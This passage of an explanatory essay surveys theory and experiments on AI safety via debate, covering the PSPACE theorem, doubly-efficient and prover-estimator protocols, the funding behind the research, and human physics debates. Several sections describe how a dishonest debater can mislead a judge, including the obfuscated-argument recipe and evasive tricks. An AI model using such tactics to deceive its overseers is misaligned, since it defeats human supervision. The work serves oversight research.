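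They call the protocol instance-optimal, meaning that no other can do substantially better on any individual problem of this kind. To prove this, they treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that has access to the whole tree and can make m queries to the oracle. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is another set of human judgements that reverses the right answer but changes the checker's chance of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that is right 90% of the time in both cases must therefore make at least 0.8ρᵈ queries, or about 820 in the example with five levels. The proof assumes that all the small questions at the ends of the tree are different, and that the checker can get information about human judgement only from the oracle.

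Prover-estimator debate, an earlier protocol by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, handles the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds only on average, not for each question. Li and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee and a limit on what any such protocol can achieve. They conclude that theorists must stop treating human judgement purely as a black box to go further. The proof of IP = PSPACE does not treat computation purely as a black box, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt its methods to human judgement.

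### The people and the money

Kovařík worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Czech Technical University, and Carey was also at the Oxford institute. Neither they nor Hubinger wrote with Irving, so within about two years the 2018 paper had drawn theoretical work from researchers outside his circle.

Irving has closer ties to the 2026 papers. He co-wrote "Debate is efficient with your time" with a colleague from the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was chief scientist. Two other authors work at Google DeepMind. The remaining two, Ilan Newman of the University of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers, are complexity theorists, and one proof in the paper relies on a theorem that Newman published in 1991.

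Brown-Cohen, an author of "How to Have a Sensitive Debate", had written at least three papers on debate with Irving, who is not an author of this one. Jiawei Li was supported by a grant that Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made to Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin. Zhiyang Xun was supported by an institute of the US National Science Foundation. Aaronson's own research is also connected to the paper, which notes that fractional block sensitivity is essentially the same as a measure he defined in 2008 in a paper on quantum computing.

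Debate was part of a larger plan at the UK institute. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) sets out what one would have to establish to argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The requirements include good human input and a solution to the problem of obfuscated arguments, so they also served as a list of open problems. The institute also paid for research elsewhere, which the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving* describes as foundational work towards stronger safety guarantees.

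Irving left the institute for family reasons and in 2026 co-founded a nonprofit research organisation called Sequent. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues presented it as a collection of bets on theory and experiment, any of which might fail. Two weeks later the founders renamed it Resolution because, as Irving explained on LessWrong, a friend of his had recently started a company called Sequent. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, and through Aaronson it also supports part of the work on debate that Irving did not co-write.

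In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving explained why he chose to pursue theory, including complexity theory, one of Resolution's six initial areas. Experiments can only use existing AI systems, and he expects superintelligent ones to behave differently, but a mathematical model can describe them in advance. He also said that AI companies do hardly any theory, and that AI systems may be able to speed it up more than they speed up experiments, because a computer can check a proof.

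Theorists with no visible tie to Irving have also worked on the problem. In 2023, Xinyi Chen and colleagues studied how players could learn the equilibrium of a debate game. In 2026, Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi published *How to avoid debate*, which uses a single prover and no opponent. One of its conditions is that the computation must survive errors in a small share of the oracle's answers. Li and colleagues describe this condition as a special case of their own limit on sensitivity. Because the two groups arrived at similar restrictions from different directions, their papers together are better evidence that the restriction matters than either paper alone.

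Shared funding and authorship do not make a proof less valid, but they could influence which assumptions people question, and both 2026 papers still assume a judge who never errs. Still, there is little sign that closeness to Irving has led to flattering results. "How to Have a Sensitive Debate", co-written by one of his regular co-authors, proves a limit on debate protocols of this kind. Irving told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a superintelligent system.

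## Does the PSPACE result hold for debaters with limited computing power?

Theorem 1 assumes a polynomial-time judge and debaters with unlimited computing power. At the start of their complexity argument, Irving and colleagues allow their models "arbitrary computational power" and name the supervision signal as the only limitation. Real AI systems have to choose their statements in a feasible amount of time, and the theorem does not hold for debaters with that limit.

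If Alice, Bob and the judge all run in polynomial time, one computer could simulate all three and reach the verdict in polynomial time, so the debate can settle only questions in P. If PSPACE is larger than P, as complexity theorists believe, it contains questions on which no honest debater limited to polynomial time can play optimally.

### What an honest opening move costs

A debate of 60 turns in which every statement is a single bit can go 2⁶⁰ ways, or about a billion billion. The judge runs H once, on the debate that took place. To be sure of her first statement, Alice has to work backwards from the end of the game, finding out who wins each possible debate and then who wins from each earlier position. A computer that checks a billion debates per second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

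Alice can skip some of this work because she needs only one good statement at each of her own 30 turns, though she must be ready for both of Bob's possible replies at each of his. If she always guesses her best statement correctly, she has to check 2³⁰ debates, which takes about a second. In a debate of 200 turns, the judge still runs H once, but Alice would have to check 2¹⁰⁰ debates even if she always guessed correctly, which would take about 40 trillion years.

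Many questions have shortcuts that avoid such a search. A trained network may also choose good moves without searching far, as AlphaZero does at Go. But Theorem 1 covers only optimal play, so it gives no guarantee for debaters that are merely good.

Limits on computing power can also favour the liar. In the prime-counting game with numbers of up to 200 bits, a lying Alice only has to invent two figures that add up in each round, which takes 200 additions. Bob needs the true counts, which take about 10³⁰ steps to compute even with the best algorithm in the 2018 paper. This difference does not matter if both have unlimited computing power.

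### An objection from one of the original authors

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, including Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, released "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" in November 2023. They wrote that the original framework had limited applicability because it assumed an honest strategy able to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Earlier theory had left open whether real models could carry out the protocols efficiently, and whether a dishonest debater might gain an advantage when computing power is limited.

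In slides for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Brown-Cohen and colleagues list "Debaters are not Computationally Unbounded" among four challenges for the earlier theory. They also note that human judgement is noisy and expensive, and that lying should be harder than refuting a lie. That last point was an empirical claim in 2018, but the 2023 paper makes it part of the definition of a good protocol. The honest debater must win using feasible computation, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

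*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post presenting the paper, compares its aim to that of cryptography, where researchers prove guarantees under explicit assumptions that should also match how real systems behave.

### A debate the honest side can afford

Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a computation, M, that takes T steps, where T grows only polynomially with the length of the question. M can be a set of instructions in ordinary language. Some of its steps consult an oracle, which can supply search results as well as human judgements. When a debater consults the oracle, it uses what it learned in training to predict what a person would say. When the judge consults it, an actual person answers, so only the judge's questions take human time.

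The simplest protocol is an earlier version of the circuit method in "Debate is efficient with your time", with human judgements among the steps. Alice runs M and records the result of every step, including the judgements she expects. Bob also runs M, compares her record with his own, and points to a false step. The judge checks only that step, and consults a person when it requires human judgement.

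The paper's motivating example is a long legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose M goes through a contract clause by clause, asks whether a lawyer would call each clause dangerous, keeps a running total, and approves the contract if the total is at most one. Alice wants a bad contract approved:

| Clause | A lawyer's view | Alice's entry | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|
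| 1 | safe | safe | 0 |
| 2 | dangerous | dangerous | 1 |
| 3 | safe | safe | 1 |
| 4 | safe | safe | 1 |
| 5 | dangerous | safe | 1 |
| 6 | safe | safe | 1 |

Bob points to clause 5. The judge shows a lawyer that clause alone, learns that it is dangerous, and rules for Bob. If Alice had written "dangerous" for clause 5 and left her total at 1, Bob would have pointed to the error in her addition, and the judge would not have needed a lawyer. For a contract of 6,000 clauses, Alice and Bob would each make 6,000 predictions, and the lawyer would still read one clause.

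This protocol uses cross-examination, which here also lets the judge read only selected parts of the record. For a version without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the halving game that the 2018 paper proposed for simulations. The difference is that M is now short enough for Bob to run himself, so he can see which half is wrong.

The theorems limit each party's work as follows, up to constant factors. S is the memory M uses, l is the length of a question put to a person, and K measures how sensitive M is to small changes in people's judgements.

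| Human judgements | Time for each honest debater | Judge's time | Judgements the judge requests | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, without cross-examination | T log T | S log T | a constant number | always |
| Fixed, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | a constant number | always |
| Random, with cross-examination | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² | at least 60% of the time |

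All three guarantees hold against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. In the random case, holding about 130 debates and taking the majority verdict would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to about 99%.

### When people's answers vary

The 2023 protocol also handles computations that involve chance, which the 2018 halving game could not, because Alice no longer chooses the random outcomes. At each step, Alice states the probability of a "yes". She and Bob are then each supposed to supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the step comes out as "yes" if the fractional part of their sum is no larger than Alice's probability. That fractional part is random as long as one of them chooses at random. Each number comes from a separate copy of the debater, so neither side can adjust its number to the other's.

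If Bob thinks Alice's probability is wrong, he can stop the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks whether caffeine helps students learn. Her instructions are to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear flaws, and combine the rest. Alice discards one study and says that a person would call it flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks many raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4.

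Alice might still shade every probability by an amount too small for the judge to notice, and over T steps these amounts could add up. The theorem therefore requires M to be stable. Let p be the probability that M says "yes" when it consults the real oracle, and let p′ be the probability when it consults some other oracle. If no single answer differs in probability by more than δ between the two oracles, the theorem requires

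|p − p′| < Kδ

The theorem saves the judge work only if K is well below the square root of T.

An instruction to approve a contract only if all of its 1,000 clauses are safe fails this test. If a lawyer is certain to call every clause safe, M is certain to approve the contract. If the probability for each clause falls to 99.9%, M approves only about 37% of the time. K is therefore more than 600, and K² is far larger than the number of clauses. A decision by clear majority is much more stable, with K only about 2 when 101 raters each have a 90% chance of saying "yes".

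Even for a very stable computation (K = 1), the judge in the published protocol needs nearly 20 million human judgements, because it must measure the raters' share to within about a sixth of a percentage point. The proof requires only that this number be fixed, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. But the result is better evidence that the number of judgements need not grow with the length of the task than that it would be small.

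### What the new theorems give up

The PSPACE result does not carry over to doubly-efficient debate, which covers only computations whose steps a person could check one by one, given time to read the entire record. It saves the judge most of the labour of checking but does not let her settle harder questions. The saving is still valuable, since nobody can pay experts to read thousands of pages for each training example.

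The paper's most ambitious theorems also cover tasks in which Alice must find a solution, such as a plan or a timetable. The debaters' time limit applies only after they have the solution, so it excludes the work of finding it. A clash-free school timetable, for example, may take exponentially long to find, in which case debaters with limited computing power would have no solution to debate. Assuming that they already have one is reasonable if the system is good at finding solutions and people only need help checking them, but it leaves out much of the computation that the theory was supposed to account for.

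Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their debaters have to predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which may be more than AI systems can do. Their theorems also do not cover systematic mistakes by the people who answer in place of the oracle. Powerful systems may carry out feasible computations that no person could check from a record of feasible length. Going back to debaters with unlimited computing power for those cases would bring back obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaws the honest debater cannot feasibly find. The paper leaves open whether a model between the two would work.

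The protocol also changes how people would use a trained system. The debaters keep arguing after training, without human judges, instead of stopping at the opening answer. Users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob points to no flaw.

### One prover and no opponent

Bob's only job in the simplest protocol is to point to a false step, so a judge might replace him by checking steps at random. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), a poster at ICML in July 2026, investigates when this is enough. The UK AI Security Institute, where Irving was formerly chief scientist, supported the research through its Alignment Project.

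Chen and colleagues argue that debate assumes, perhaps unrealistically, that the two AI models have equal abilities and the right incentives to argue, and that one is truthful. The assumption of equal abilities matters less in doubly-efficient debate, where an honest debater who can run M defeats even an opponent with unlimited computing power. The concern about incentives is harder to dismiss, because no theorem about a game's rules guarantees that a trained system will play honestly.

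Replacing Bob is difficult because the most powerful theorems about single provers, including IP = PSPACE, can fail when a computation uses an arbitrary oracle. A result "relativises" if it holds for every oracle. The 2018 debate theorem relativises, and Chen and colleagues quote the UK institute's alignment team as saying that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

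In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no single-prover method of this kind works efficiently for all computations. The contract example shows why. Suppose one dangerous clause among 6,000 is enough to reject the contract. A judge who checks 60 clauses at random has a 1% chance of finding it, whereas Bob points her directly to it.

Chen and colleagues get around this by restricting the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, even if those errors change the questions that follow. Their most economical protocol for robust computations works like this:

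1. The prover runs the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, which prevents it from changing the list later.
2. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a list that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result. This proof takes the oracle's answers as given.
3. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and checks those answers with a person.

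If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the random checks will probably find one. If fewer are false, the result is correct anyway. With 10,000 human judgements and ε = 1%, the judge checks 200. A prover who falsified just over 1% of the answers would go undetected about 13% of the time, and more checks would lower that chance. The judge would still need only 200 checks if there were ten million judgements.

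The fingerprint and the proof work only against provers with feasible computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a protocol that works against unlimited provers. In that protocol, the judge must make more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers, and her running time can grow with the number of questions.

Chen and colleagues drop the robustness condition in another protocol, which needs only one query to the oracle. It assumes that a low-degree polynomial gives the oracle's answers, so one check at a random point will almost certainly expose a false set of answers, much as in Shamir's proof. They suggest that the oracle could be a database such as the web, encoded as a polynomial. Someone trustworthy would still have to supply the polynomial's values at points that match no entry in the database. The protocol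 also suits human judgement poorly, because most points correspond to no question that anyone could ask a person.

Chen and colleagues show that debate is unnecessary for conclusions that survive scattered errors. They argue that conclusions based on human judgement should be this robust anyway, because people make mistakes, and that asking several people and taking the majority can often make them so. Majority voting doesn't help with the contract, however. Suppose 101 lawyers vote on each of the 6,000 clauses, and 10 of them would call the dangerous clause safe. A lying prover can win a majority for that clause by falsifying only 41 of the 606,000 votes. The protocol would then need nearly 30,000 checks, more than the number of clauses. An opponent is still useful when one well-hidden error can reverse the answer and the opponent can find it.

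All of these protocols also require everyone to know the computation in advance. Chen and colleagues list three open problems: how to handle tasks that people do not know how to describe, whether realistic tasks are robust, and whether anyone could run the protocols efficiently in practice.

Some debate theorists have also moved away from exchanges of counterarguments. In a list of open problems, the UK's AISI says that the later prover-estimator protocol drops these exchanges, and asks whether a better protocol could restore them while keeping the prover-estimator protocol's advantages.

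### Did the PSPACE result mislead anyone?

The theorem is correct, and "AI safety via debate" states the theorem's assumption openly and presents the argument as an analogy, so it would be unfair to call the theorem misleading. Brown-Cohen and colleagues object to the assumption but do not say it was hidden.

A looser reading is that debate lets a person supervise any system that can solve problems in PSPACE. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) call this conclusion "tempting" and say it motivated the 2018 paper. They don't accept it, partly because they expect AI's advantage over people to come more from learned knowledge than from computing power. Their attribution has some basis, since the 2018 introduction mentions agents exponentially smarter than the judge. Lechner and colleagues also write that early work assumed an AI could solve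 a PSPACE-complete problem (one of the hardest in the class), but Irving and colleagues assumed this only for their analogy.

The abstract of "Debate is efficient with your time" also encourages the looser reading. In it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe PSPACE/poly as "the class of problems which debate can efficiently decide". They call a debate efficient if it has polynomial length and a polynomial-time judge, and they assume all-powerful debaters. The introduction mentions this assumption, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily conclude that the whole procedure is feasible. Irving co-wrote this paper too, more than two years after helping to make the objection about computing power.

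Irving and colleagues went too far in 2018 when they took the theorem as grounds for hope that debate could solve alignment "without sacrificing model strength". That would follow if debaters with limited computing power simply answered fewer questions and stayed honest on the rest. The theorem gives no reason to expect this, because a liar may be able to construct a false argument that the honest side lacks the computing power to refute. They do warn about lies that an opponent cannot refute, but only later in the paper, in the section on variants of the game.

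## Can an honest debater always find the flaw in a false argument?

In 2019, OpenAI's own researchers encountered lies that nobody could refute while testing debate between people. Barnes, Christiano, Irving and their colleague Long Ouyang had people with some expertise argue about physics in front of judges who knew little physics. The researchers reasoned that rules which got honest answers from human experts might also work for training AI systems, and that if no rules worked on the experts, superhuman systems would probably be hard to supervise too.

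### Debates about icebergs

The first debates had few rules. Two people took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many crowd workers. It planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. The single-explanation condition resembles what later researchers called consultancy. But the crowd workers rushed. The team then switched to very able judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

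The team then stopped looking for statistically significant improvements and set a higher standard. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and everyone involved should feel that dishonest answers were at a basic disadvantage. In later experiments on hidden stories, the best result with human judges was 88%, just under the 90% threshold.

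Barnes and colleagues also tried questions about texts that the judge could not read, but they preferred problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which force a judge to deal with concepts she doesn't have. One problem asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight of water.) One debater argued honestly for the right answer, and the other argued for a wrong one. According to Barnes and Christiano's December 2020 post *Debate update*, the team later accepted only judges who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

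Dishonest debaters could evade questions. In one exchange, the honest side asked whether the answer would change if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. The other side asked what "varying" meant and added a question of its own. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and in many debates the two sides ended up repeating their best points. A dishonest debater who spoke first could also frame the problem misleadingly, so that each claim was true but the conclusion was wrong.

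The team added a rule for each trick they found:

| What the liar did | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Each side makes a few short claims, the debate moves to one disputed claim, and the winner of the last round wins |
| Made true claims that misled when taken together | Debaters may dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Changed the meaning of a phrase when challenged | Cross-examination |
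| Kept returning to the same question | A debater pays a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Claimed to be surer than the evidence allowed | The score punishes confident mistakes heavily |

The payment rule uses the debaters' knowledge of who is right. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can pay to go there and win back more than she spent. A liar who attacks a sound argument keeps paying without ever finding a mistake. The last rule fixes a flaw in counting wins. If the honest probability of a claim is 98% and the liar says 99.99%, the liar looks better 98 times out of 100. Under the new score, the liar gains a little each of those times and loses far more on the other two.

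### Cross-examination

Ambiguity gave the most trouble. In a version of the iceberg problem, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Displacement" could mean that of the ice alone, which does increase but doesn't make the water spill, or that of the ice and air together, which would matter for spilling but doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by picking the meaning that made it true. Barnes and colleagues could not simply punish ambiguity, because honest debaters were also ambiguous when they had 250 characters to explain unfamiliar physics.

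Barnes first thought of making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can do that when an opponent can ask about anything. Christiano mentioned this to Chelsea Voss, who had once worked on a similar mechanism from complexity theory, and she suggested asking a version of the debater that does not know what happened later. Bob asks a copy of Alice, saved when she made her statement, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers consistently, he attacks the step that the answer makes false, and if it doesn't, he shows the judge the contradiction. For human debaters, the team proposed having a teammate who has read the debate only up to that statement answer in the debater's place, but they had not yet tested this.

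Cross-examination also changed the theory. In the 2018 halving game, Alice states what a computation's memory contains at the halfway point. If the memory is too large to write down in the debate, she can describe it only vaguely, and very many exact states may fit her description. Some follow from the start and others lead to her false ending, so she can defend whichever half Bob challenges. In cross-examination, Bob asks an early copy of Alice questions, each about one bit of the memory at one moment. Because the copy cannot adjust its answers to the dispute, they work like one fixed record of the whole computation, which nobody ever writes out. Bob follows this record to a false step and shows the judge the few bits involved.

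On this basis, Barnes and colleagues claimed that cross-examination expands the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, where a "yes" answer can have an exponentially long proof. The claim again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it also requires Bob to be able to predict Alice's answers. The team thought he could because both debaters are copies of one model. They also suspected that the game might have no equilibrium, since each debater benefits from surprising its opponent but also from agreeing with its own copies.

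### An argument too big for either side

None of these rules helped when Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water further. She was sure that without friction both squirt equally far, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater she could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts further. As the honest debater she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake.

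A judge might have believed the perpetual motion argument anyway. But she would then have been weighing two large arguments in a subject she didn't understand, which debate is supposed to prevent by narrowing the dispute to one small claim.

Barnes and colleagues worked out how the same thing could happen in a counting game like the one with primes. Suppose both debaters know the true total for a large range, but can count exactly only within small ranges and must estimate in between. Alice adds 8 to the total and spreads the excess evenly each time she splits a figure. Bob has no reason to prefer either half, so he picks one at random, and on average it contains half of the excess. If it takes 30 halvings to reach a range small enough to count, he has about a 1 in 130 million chance of finding an error there. In the 2018 version, Bob never has to guess because he knows the true count for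 each half.

By December 2020 this problem was known as an "obfuscated argument". Barnes and Christiano define this as an argument whose conclusion both debaters know is false, but in which only a few steps are wrong, there are too many steps to search, and neither debater knows where the wrong ones are. They illustrate it with a number that is hard to factor, as does *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025).

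Let N be the product of two secret primes, each 1,024 bits long. A quick test shows both debaters that N is composite but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a feasible way to find them. Alice claims that N is prime. A composite number always has a factor between 2 and its square root, so she divides the numbers in that interval into 1,000 ranges, each about equally likely to contain the factor. She then claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N, and 999 of these 1,000 claims are true.

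Bob knows that one claim is false but has to guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into 1,000 as well and he must guess again. It takes about 103 rounds to reach a single number, and his chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸. He almost certainly picks a wrong range at the start, which gives Alice a true claim to defend. The judge eventually divides N by one number, finds a remainder, and awards the game to Alice.

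The moves are the same as in the prime-counting game, and an unlimited Bob would win both because he could factor N and choose the right range each time. Theorem 1 does not capture the difference between the games because it assumes optimal play. An optimal Bob finds every false subclaim by definition, so the theorem does not distinguish a flaw he can see at a glance from one that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. The problem also arises with easy questions. The judge H can test alone whether N is prime, but Alice wins by replacing that question with hard ones.

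Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work. An honest debater can explain to the judge that an expert would notice a mistake in the primality test's short proof, but that nobody should expect Bob to find the factors. They worry more about arguments in ordinary subjects, where the judge gets no such warning, and they give a recipe for making them. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that has about an even chance of being true and that nobody present can check. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the implication is false exactly when A is true, so exactly one of her two claims is false. She can defend each claim the same way, so after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and Bob doesn't know which one is false.

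### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

An honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true but depends on a thousand steps, all of which must be correct, and Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't find it. The judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't. If she accepts arguments in which nobody can find a flaw, a dishonest debater can win by obfuscation. If she rejects them, a debater can defeat a long honest argument by claiming that it has a mistake somewhere.

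Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest physics arguments for comparison. Each argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of its tree filled in. The debaters' largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to expect of a judge.

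A commenter suggested that the honest debater could open a new debate about whether her opponent's argument was of this kind. This may help sometimes, but an expert often suspects an argument because she has seen which approaches turn out messy, and she may be unable to show a layperson that she is right. Another commenter proposed that both sides write out their whole case first, which works only if the cases are short enough to write out.

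The experimental evidence is thin given the problem's later influence. Barnes and Christiano said they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, but they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Barnes told AXRP in 2021 that the team had mostly "eyeballed" the arguments, and that she didn't think they had established the result well enough that it should convince other people. The factoring example shows that obfuscation is possible in principle, if factoring is as hard as it seems. How often people or AI systems could obfuscate arguments in ordinary language remained a matter of judgement.

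Barnes and Christiano still concluded that they had been overly optimistic in hoping that debaters with clever internal shortcuts could guide a judge through arguments far too large for anyone to write out. If the honest debater has only polynomial time, they wrote, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may flip coins and accept a small chance of error. Cross-examination had extended the reach of debate to NEXP in theory, but that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Without that assumption, debate could reach little further than checking a written proof.

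They credited Irving and others with raising the general problem years earlier, and the LessWrong commenter who wrote in 2018 about resource-intensive private computations had noticed a version of it too. Their own contribution was the observation that people could create the problem on purpose, in plain English, while appearing to debate honestly.

Barnes at first found debate unpromising because political debate is so bad. She came to see it as a fair test of the best anyone could hope for, reasoning that supervision looks hopeless anyway if people don't favour the truth even slightly when two equally matched debaters argue. By the time of the AXRP interview, she had stopped working on debate. She said obfuscated arguments made it "significantly less powerful than we were hoping", and that it would need to be combined with another method.

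Barnes was thinking especially of knowledge that doesn't come from step-by-step reasoning. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to state how well it worked on each half of the training data, then on each half of those halves, and so on. No efficient model stores this information. Barnes and Christiano turned to Christiano's idea of learning the prior, or imitative generalisation, which aims to make what a model has learned from data trustworthy without such a defence.

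### Asking Bob for probabilities

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation because Alice writes out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this record can be too long to write. In that case, debaters have to break the problem into parts again, and obfuscation returns.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to keep the parts and remove the guessing. Alice, the prover, breaks up the claim. Bob, the estimator, never has to say which part is false. He only says how likely each part is to be true, and the burden of finding a mistake moves to Alice, who has to find one in his probabilities. The debate runs like this:

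1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, taking the earlier ones into account.
4. A trusted source of random numbers marks each subclaim true or false at Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule combines the marks into a verdict on the claim.
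5. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random marks.

If p is Bob's probability for the claim under debate, Alice's payoff for the round is

s × (verdict − p)

where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false, and s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers. Suppose he said 70% and she said "too low". She gains 0.3 if the verdict is true and loses 0.7 if it is false. If his new probabilities also imply 70%, she breaks even on average. She profits only when he has contradicted himself, or human judgement contradicts him, and she has correctly predicted in which direction.

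Now Alice tries her 1,000 ranges again. Bob says that N has no chance of being prime, and gives each range a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the factor. He ties these estimates together so that exactly one range contains it. Together they always imply that N is composite, as he said, so Alice gains nothing from combining them. When she picks a single range, it almost certainly contains no factor, and Bob's 99.9% estimate that it contains none is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. If she splits that range into 1,000 more, his next error is about one in a million. Alice may know as well as Bob does that his numbers are guesses, but she cannot make much money from it.

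Alice has little to gain from the later rounds, so she depends on a small payment at the start. She gets it if her answer matches a random draw made using Bob's opening probability. If Bob's probabilities look like the truth to her, the draw will match her answer more often when she is right, so she does best to answer correctly.

An honest Alice needs protection from a dishonest Bob too. Suppose he rates a true claim at only 20%. In the next round he can rate the subclaims highly, which contradicts the 20% and earns Alice a reward, or he can underrate some of them, and she continues the debate on the most underrated one. Eventually he contradicts himself or meets a human who disagrees with him. The stakes rise each round so that her gain then outweighs her earlier losses.

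By the main theorem, for any strategy Alice might use, Bob has one whose probabilities she can't tell from the truth on average, and it doesn't need much more computing power than hers. How much more depends on how many subclaims she makes at a time. With q subclaims, the computing power Bob needs grows in proportion to q × 4^q. That factor is about ten million for ten subclaims and has more than 600 digits for 1,000, so the general guarantee is useful only when Alice makes few subclaims at a time. In the factoring example, Bob doesn't need the guarantee because he can see that guessing evenly is reasonable.

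### Arguments that are true but fragile

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result depends on an assumption they call stability, which limits how much a conclusion's probability may change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. In the June 2025 version of the paper, if every subclaim's probability changes by less than ε, the conclusion's probability must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1.

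Suppose five pieces of evidence are all sound, and Bob lowers the probability of each by ten percentage points. If the conclusion needs only a majority of them, its probability falls by less than one point, so the argument is stable. If it needs all five, its probability falls by 41 points, so the argument is unstable.

Without stability, debate can fail on a long proof. Alice has a correct proof of 1,000 steps and knows that every step is right. Bob wants to give her conclusion a probability of only 20%, so he rates each step at 99.84%. His ratings are consistent with that 20%, because 0.9984 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.2. Alice can pick any step and prove it, but this exposes an error of only 0.16 percentage points, so Bob receives almost no penalty for being badly wrong about the conclusion.

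This is the same stalemate that Barnes and Christiano described, except that Bob now wins when neither side can locate a flaw. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, but an honest prover with an unstable argument loses. This is the safer default. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can stop a dishonest Alice from winning even when her argument is unstable. They need stability only to guarantee that a truthful Alice can win.

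They suggest that the two kinds of argument might be handled separately, with a computer checking mathematical proofs and debate covering conclusions that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. In their software example, Bob reviews Alice's code and cannot find a bug, but estimates where bugs are likely. Alice then has to supply enough tests to show that the code probably works, even if Bob doubts any one of them. This approach suits much of science and engineering, but not a legal contract in which a single clause can cost millions.

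Alice can make a fragile argument stable by backing each claim with many pieces of evidence and taking a vote, but the evidence has to be independent. Twenty studies that share a faulty instrument can all be wrong. The protocol does not check for independence, and in this case a false assumption does endanger safety. The guarantee also holds only on average, the weakness that Li and colleagues later addressed.

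In their acknowledgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Barnes for pressing them on the stability requirement, which they call a primary limitation that they are still working to understand. In July 2026 they released a revised paper that corrects an error in the original main theorem. In the revised version, ρ describes how fast errors can grow from one level of the debate to the next, and getting a useful training signal from a debate with d levels takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. If Bob instead picked one of q subclaims at random each time, it would take about qᵈ. With five levels, ten subclaims and ρ = 2, the revised method would need roughly 32 debates, and random selection would need roughly 100,000.

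### One condition among several

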